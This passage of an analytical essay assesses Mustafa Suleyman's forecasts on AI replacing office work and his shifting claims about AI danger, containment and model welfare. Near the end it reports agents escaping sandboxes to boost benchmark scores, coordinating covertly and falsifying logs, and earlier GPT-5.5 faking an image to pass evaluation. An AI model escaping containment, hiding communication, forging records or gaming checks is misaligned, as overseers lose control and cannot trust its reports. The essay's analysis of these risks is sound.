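At 15.8%, the score was far below "most", but it rose more than sixfold in about nine months. If it kept gaining the same number of percentage points a month, it would pass 50% around June 2028. Scores on tests like this often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first and then quickly through the middle. Such a curve through the same two points passes 50% around the end of February 2027. These dates are close to Suleyman's, but they are extrapolated from two points, and the test conditions changed between them. Some of the gain came from the newer agents' better tools, including a second AI that criticised drafts until they improved.

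Models have also become much better at operating ordinary software, which most office work requires. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken almost twice as long. Latent Space, which had early access to Astra, called it one of a new class of models that are fully capable AI engineers.

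Suleyman said on the Moonshots podcast that a Microsoft system was about four times as accurate as doctors at diagnosing rare cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. People objected that the doctors had worked without help. He said that letting them use Google search or the AI itself narrowed the gap only a little. But hard written cases suit a language model, and most of a doctor's work is nothing like them.

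### The case against

Good scores on set tasks may not carry over to a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests in the same week that Suleyman's forecast made headlines. They expected AI that improved on the tests to become more useful in practice, but thought the tasks were too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole professions. Much of office work consists of finding out what the goal is, whereas a freelance brief states the goal and comes with the files attached.

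Epoch's experience in November 2026 supports this. It tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capabilities index. Epoch is only one small research organisation, and its work is demanding, but these were among the strongest public models, and August 2027 was nine months away.

Berkeley researchers found something similar with Agents' Last Exam, a broader test of more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, including law and finance. The College Fix reported that agents could do a meaningful fraction of the tasks, but every agent, including Fable 5, scored 0% on the hardest tier. This test fits Suleyman's claim better than the Remote Labor Index, which leans towards design, video and audio and has little of the accounting and legal work he named.

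Checking the work is also a problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, and it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a polished picture of a bathroom, though its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this. If AI can't reliably tell good work from bad, a person has to check it, and the task isn't fully automated.

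The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) argues more generally that people who predict the end of white-collar work underestimate what other people's jobs involve. It also suggests that faster output could create more work in coordination and decision-making.

The December forecast seems plausible, but the February one does not. AI might well beat people at most well-specified computer tasks by the end of 2028. For companies to have fully automated most of their professional computer work by August 2027, models would have to be able to do employees' work reliably within months, and companies would have to reorganise around them almost immediately. Todd's review would allow a company leader three times as long, but even that only moves the deadline to August 2030.

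### What has happened to jobs

Automating the same tasks can have very different effects on jobs, depending on demand. Suppose each accountant at a firm works 40 hours a week, and AI can do 30 hours of that work but checking the results takes 10 hours. Each accountant can now finish the same work in 20 hours. If lower prices lead clients to want twice as much accounting, the firm keeps all its accountants. If clients want no more than before, it needs only half of them.

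For this reason, Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, although he expects future jobs to be radically different. Suleyman is gloomier about the transition. He told Moonshots that AI would hit labour markets perhaps 10 or 20 years before it made services cheap, and that the gap would be "very destabilising".

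Figures up to early 2026 show that AI was widely used but had modest effects on employment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Angelo cites a count of about 55,000 American job cuts linked to AI in 2025. Angelo also cites a report that lawyers and accountants were using AI for specific tasks such as document review, with marginal gains in productivity.

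Displacement would probably show first in freelancing, since a client can stop hiring a freelancer without dismissing anyone. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that they found demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%. Education, job history and client ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one. So some clients may be paying less attention to expertise and more to price.

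OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a more optimistic November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between kinds of work, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion, but it doesn't conflict with the UCLA result, because work can shrink in one category and grow in another. The UCLA data end before Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra came out, so they can't show how the strongest models of 2026 have affected demand. Still, a 7% fall in about three years after ChatGPT's release is a very slow start for a change that Suleyman expected to be mostly complete by August 2027.

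## How his claims about danger and containment changed

Suleyman now warns much more strongly about AI escaping human control than he did in 2023, though he is also much more willing to build the systems that worry him. In September 2023 he thought talk of superintelligence had distracted policymakers from more practical dangers, and said Inflection wasn't trying to build it. By November 2025 he was leading a superintelligence team at Microsoft and writing that nobody he had met could explain how to keep such a system safe.

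### What he thought in 2023

Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that people should separate misuse, in which people with bad intentions use AI to do serious harm, from autonomy risk, in which the AI itself acts outside human control.

Suleyman thought misuse was the near-term problem. He said models already made it easier to develop a chemical or biological weapon, because they could coach someone through finding equipment and solving problems in the lab. But he thought developers could greatly reduce this ability. He didn't think the release of Llama 2 had added much to the danger, since so much of the information was on the web anyway, which suggests that even his near-term worry was mostly about future models.

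On autonomy, he saw no evidence that AI was heading for an intelligence explosion, in which a system keeps improving itself until people can't control it, so he saw no need to slow down. He stood by "a decade timeframe" for that kind of danger and saw a "nontrivial percentage" chance of some kind of existential threat within the decade, but he didn't give a figure.

Suleyman named two capabilities that would bring the danger closer. The first was autonomy by design, where developers build a system to set its own goals, use any tools and make decisions without human oversight. The second was recursive self-improvement, where a system rewrites its own code or retrains itself. He said Inflection was working on neither, and promised to step back from them when it became necessary. The promise can't be tested because he didn't say how to tell when that would be.

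Suleyman took this position partly to persuade officials. He had found that they tended to decide superintelligence was too speculative for them, but that national security people listened when he talked about bad actors. He was also tired of hearing about the paperclip thought experiment, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips destroys everything else. At the end of the interview, Wiblin asked whether a problem ten years away was still urgent, and Suleyman agreed completely that it was. He wanted ten times as many people working on misalignment (AI pursuing goals that its makers didn't intend) and said he had only been discussing tactics.

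But tactics don't explain two of his claims about how AI behaves. He rejected the idea that a model might suddenly get "out of the box", deceive people and acquire resources, and called this kind of anthropomorphism the wrong metaphor. He also thought models became easier to align as they got larger, which he described as "a great story". He now talks very differently about both.

### Wiblin's two objections

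Wiblin suggested that Suleyman's dates didn't fit together. If an AI might be able to run a very profitable business in two years, he asked, what would it still lack that kept it from being dangerous for ten? Suleyman replied that a person would still oversee the business, and that people could misuse such an AI long before it could escape their control.

An AI that sells kitchenware while a person manages the bank account isn't a threat to humanity. But an agent that could do the rest of the work itself would already have much of the autonomy Suleyman had named as a warning sign. His two dates are consistent only if the warning signs appear about eight years before the danger, and he gave little reason to expect such a long gap.

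Wiblin also asked whether Suleyman was speeding up the race he complained about. *The Coming Wave* called for buying time and slowing down, but Inflection was building its supercomputer. Suleyman replied that the main threat to states came from the spread of powerful models, so training a larger chatbot wasn't dangerous in itself. He added that commercial and geopolitical incentives were strong enough that others would build these models without him. Taking part had at least got Inflection a place at the White House, where seven companies signed voluntary safety commitments in July 2023.

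The argument about incentives applies just as well later as it did in 2023. If Inflection's staying out would have made no difference then, stepping back from autonomous systems later would make no difference either, and every other lab could say the same. This is a good argument for rules that bind everyone, which Suleyman did want, but it undermines his promise to step back on his own.

### The containment measures and the pause

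The ten steps in *The Coming Wave* include an "Apollo programme" for technical safety research, outside audits of AI models, and using choke points, such as the supply of advanced chips, to slow development. When Wiblin asked which measures should become law, Suleyman started with "scale audits", which would make companies disclose how large their latest models were. He also wanted a framework to stop models from helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and a rule against using models for electioneering.

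Audits have made the most progress. In July 2023 Microsoft (2023) promised that independent experts would try to make any new, highly capable model it trained misbehave before release. The promise was voluntary, and Microsoft kept control over how much of the results to share. Suleyman joined eight months later, so he can't take credit for it. The European Union has gone further. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers to notify regulators about models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, about half of what GPT-4 took, and to test those models for serious risks. This is close to the scale audit Suleyman asked for.

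The record on choke points is less clear. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, before the book came out, and Suleyman estimated that the restrictions slowed Chinese training by 30% to 50%. But they were meant to hold back a rival, and they did nothing to slow American labs or give safety researchers more time. Nobody seems to have started anything close to the scale of the Apollo programme.

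Suleyman also wanted "a conversation—and, likely, a pause" before anyone released an AI that could pass the Modern Turing Test. Companies seem to have released agents without such a pause. Microsoft itself was promoting Copilot Actions by the end of 2025, and Andon Labs has since let agents run online businesses on their own.

Suleyman could fairly answer that it's too early for a pause because none of these agents can pass the test. But companies improve their agents gradually, so there may be no obvious day on which to stop. If the pause has to wait until an agent has made the million dollars, that agent will already have been released, though the pause was supposed to come first.

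### Seemingly conscious AI and the dispute with Anthropic

In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (August 2025), Suleyman warned about "seemingly conscious AI", a system that isn't conscious but imitates consciousness so well that its claims about its inner life sound just like a person's. He thought developers could build one with existing technology and some that would mature within two to three years, or by August 2028. The ingredients included a long memory, an empathetic personality, apparent desires of its own and the freedom to use tools without asking for approval. He thought anyone with a laptop and some cloud credits could put most of them together.

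Suleyman called the arrival of this kind of AI "inevitable", but the forecast can't be tested because he didn't say whom the AI would have to convince. He noted that some people reportedly already believed their AI was God. If convincing them is enough, the forecast had come true before he made it, but a sceptical philosopher might never be convinced.

His main worry was that people would campaign for AI rights and "model welfare", the idea that AI systems may deserve moral consideration. Supporters argue that people owe some consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. Suleyman called this "both premature, and frankly dangerous".

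A year later, in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he criticized Anthropic for training Claude on a document, which it calls a constitution, that describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. Suleyman argued that this is circular because a model trained on a text saying it may be conscious will express uncertainty about whether it is, so what it says isn't evidence of anything.

He is right about that, but the same applies to Microsoft, whose draft code of conduct for its models says they are "not conscious". A model trained on that text would presumably deny being conscious, and its denial wouldn't be evidence either.

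Suleyman also objected that Anthropic encourages Claude to act like a person. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic held a "retirement interview" with an old model, Claude Opus 3, and gave it a blog after it expressed a wish to keep sharing its reflections.

His last objection was that consciousness very likely depends on biology. He relied on the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who has pointed out that simulating a storm doesn't make it rain inside the computer. Seth is more cautious than Suleyman, who states flatly that AIs are not conscious. In a 2025 paper that Suleyman cites, Seth concluded that conscious AI was unlikely on the current path but would become more plausible as systems became more like brains or living things.

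In December 2026 Suleyman went further and said that only something with a "biologically instantiated pain network" could suffer, as Lichtenberg reported. When the interviewer raised research showing that models can form internal patterns that work something like pain, Suleyman replied that these had no manifestation in biology. But if suffering is biological by definition, no finding about a model's internals could disprove his claim.

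His safety argument is better because it doesn't depend on who is right about consciousness. An AI that has learned to expect rights might resist being switched off, even if it feels nothing. The concern is reasonable, but he hasn't offered experimental evidence that training like Anthropic's has this effect.

### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman announced his superintelligence team in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He described "humanist superintelligence" as very capable AI that stays under human control, works mostly on specific problems such as medical diagnosis, and has limited autonomy. He told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*).

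Suleyman acknowledged in the essay that this would be hard. Because a superintelligence could keep improving itself, he argued, people would have to contain and align it forever, and every lab and government would have to take part. He also conceded that less careful developers might be able to move faster.

It isn't clear that his solution fits the problem. He defined superintelligence as an open-ended ability to learn that would take AI far beyond people in all activities. A system that only diagnoses diseases might well be easier to contain, but it isn't a superintelligence by that definition. If Microsoft builds a general system, it will still have to limit the system's autonomy, a problem he said nobody had solved.

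Microsoft put some of these ideas into a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Microsoft's models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure. The draft also rejects welfare and rights for models. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) adds that the draft bans help with weapons of mass destruction and offensive cyber operations.

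The draft is a statement of intent, because Microsoft was not yet training models on it. The company planned to publish a revised version in late 2026 and use it to guide models from 2027, so it is too early to grade the code.

### The Hugging Face hack and the decade estimate

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. By Suleyman's account, roughly 1,200 agents, each supposedly sealed in its own container, were assigned to score as high as they could on a benchmark. They built a message board inside an internal package repository and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break out onto the internet and look for information that would raise their scores. They also falsified records of what they had done.

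BNN Bloomberg reports roughly 700 agents, while Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) mentions two models. Both can be true, because one model can run as many agents at once. The two agent counts may differ because not every agent given the task took part in the hack.

Suleyman called the incident "a warning shot" and said it was time for the labs to coordinate. He wrote that the agents had shown they could "coordinate, deceive, escape, and self-sacrifice". In 2023, he had called a very similar picture the wrong metaphor. As late as August 2025, he had dismissed as "simplistic anthropomorphism" the fear that deception might emerge without anyone designing it.

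In his defence, Suleyman had said that developers would first have to build systems with memory, goals and the ability to learn from their own actions. OpenAI had given its agents a goal and the means to pursue it, but it presumably didn't design them to forge their logs. If ordinary agents with an ordinary goal can end up doing that, it isn't very reassuring that someone has to build them first.

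The agents in the hack were trying to cheat on a test, and there is no sign that they retrained themselves or caused mass harm. The hack was therefore not the existential threat that Suleyman had placed about a decade away, and his estimate remains pending until about September 2033.

The "nontrivial percentage" is untestable, and three years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about it. If the risk over ten years were 5%, spread evenly, the chance of getting through the first three years would be about 98%. If the risk were 50%, the chance would still be about 81%, so even someone who had badly underestimated the danger would probably have seen no catastrophe yet.

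His view that there was no need to slow down has held up less well. In 2023 he described warning signs that the danger he saw as ten years away might come sooner, and one of them, autonomous agents, is now common. He also expected misuse of agents by criminals or terrorists to come first, but the order now looks different, since the incident he uses to show the urgency of AI safety involved agents acting on their own.

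Suleyman also cites the hack as an argument against model welfare, asking readers to imagine that the agents had believed they had feelings and rights. But the agents were trying to get a better benchmark score, so the incident is much better evidence that agents can pursue an ordinary goal too aggressively than that beliefs about rights make them dangerous.

His language has changed too. In a 2024 TED talk he suggested thinking of AI as a "digital species", mostly presented it as a companion to people, and warned against taking the phrase too literally. In September 2026, according to *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species* (Hunt, 2026), he told the BBC that AI without proper controls could evolve into a "silicon species" that competes with humans. That phrase sits awkwardly with his complaints about anthropomorphism, though AI could compete with people without feeling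 anything.

### Why he changed

| Subject | September 2023 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A distraction, and not Inflection's aim | The aim of his team at Microsoft, with limits |
| AI that deceives and escapes | The wrong metaphor | Something agents have already done |
| Controlling stronger models | Alignment improves with size | An immense challenge |
| Autonomous agents | Inflection stays away from them | Microsoft offers them |
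| Capabilities to watch | Autonomy and self-improvement | The same |

Suleyman's job at Microsoft best explains why he formed the superintelligence team. When he joined, the company's deal with OpenAI clearly limited what he could do, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). He announced the team soon after the companies renegotiated the deal, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the move as an attempt to catch up. New evidence of danger can't explain the team, because the Hugging Face hack came eight months after the announcement, and such evidence would be a strange reason to start building superintelligence.

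The hack helps explain why he now talks about AI that deceives and escapes, but his tone had already changed by November 2025. He wrote then that nobody knew what might emerge from autonomous systems that kept improving, only three months after he had dismissed fears that AI could improve itself without being designed to. The two statements are compatible, since in November he was discussing systems that developers had deliberately built to improve themselves. Still, the danger became much more relevant to him once his own team was working towards superintelligence.

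There is also some evidence that he has held the same view all along. He has worried about autonomy and self-improvement since at least 2023, when he admitted that he was playing down misalignment in public for tactical reasons. But a constant view doesn't explain why he once kept his company away from autonomous agents and now promotes them.

In December 2026 Suleyman said that safety, alignment and containment were "the only thing that matters", and that Microsoft was "deliberately" two or three months behind the frontier because the cost of being there was very high. Lichtenberg presented the lag as part of Suleyman's concern for safety, but it is unclear from the quotation whether he meant danger or money. In 2023 Wiblin described Anthropic as holding back from being first to train or release stronger models, and Suleyman didn't believe that it was avoiding being first to train them.

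His own claim deserves similar scepticism. Microsoft had announced its superintelligence team only 13 months earlier, and it released its first reasoning model in 2026, according to TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first*. It would probably have been behind the leading labs anyway. Staying two or three months behind would also do little for containment, because open-weight models are only about four months behind by Epoch AI's measure.
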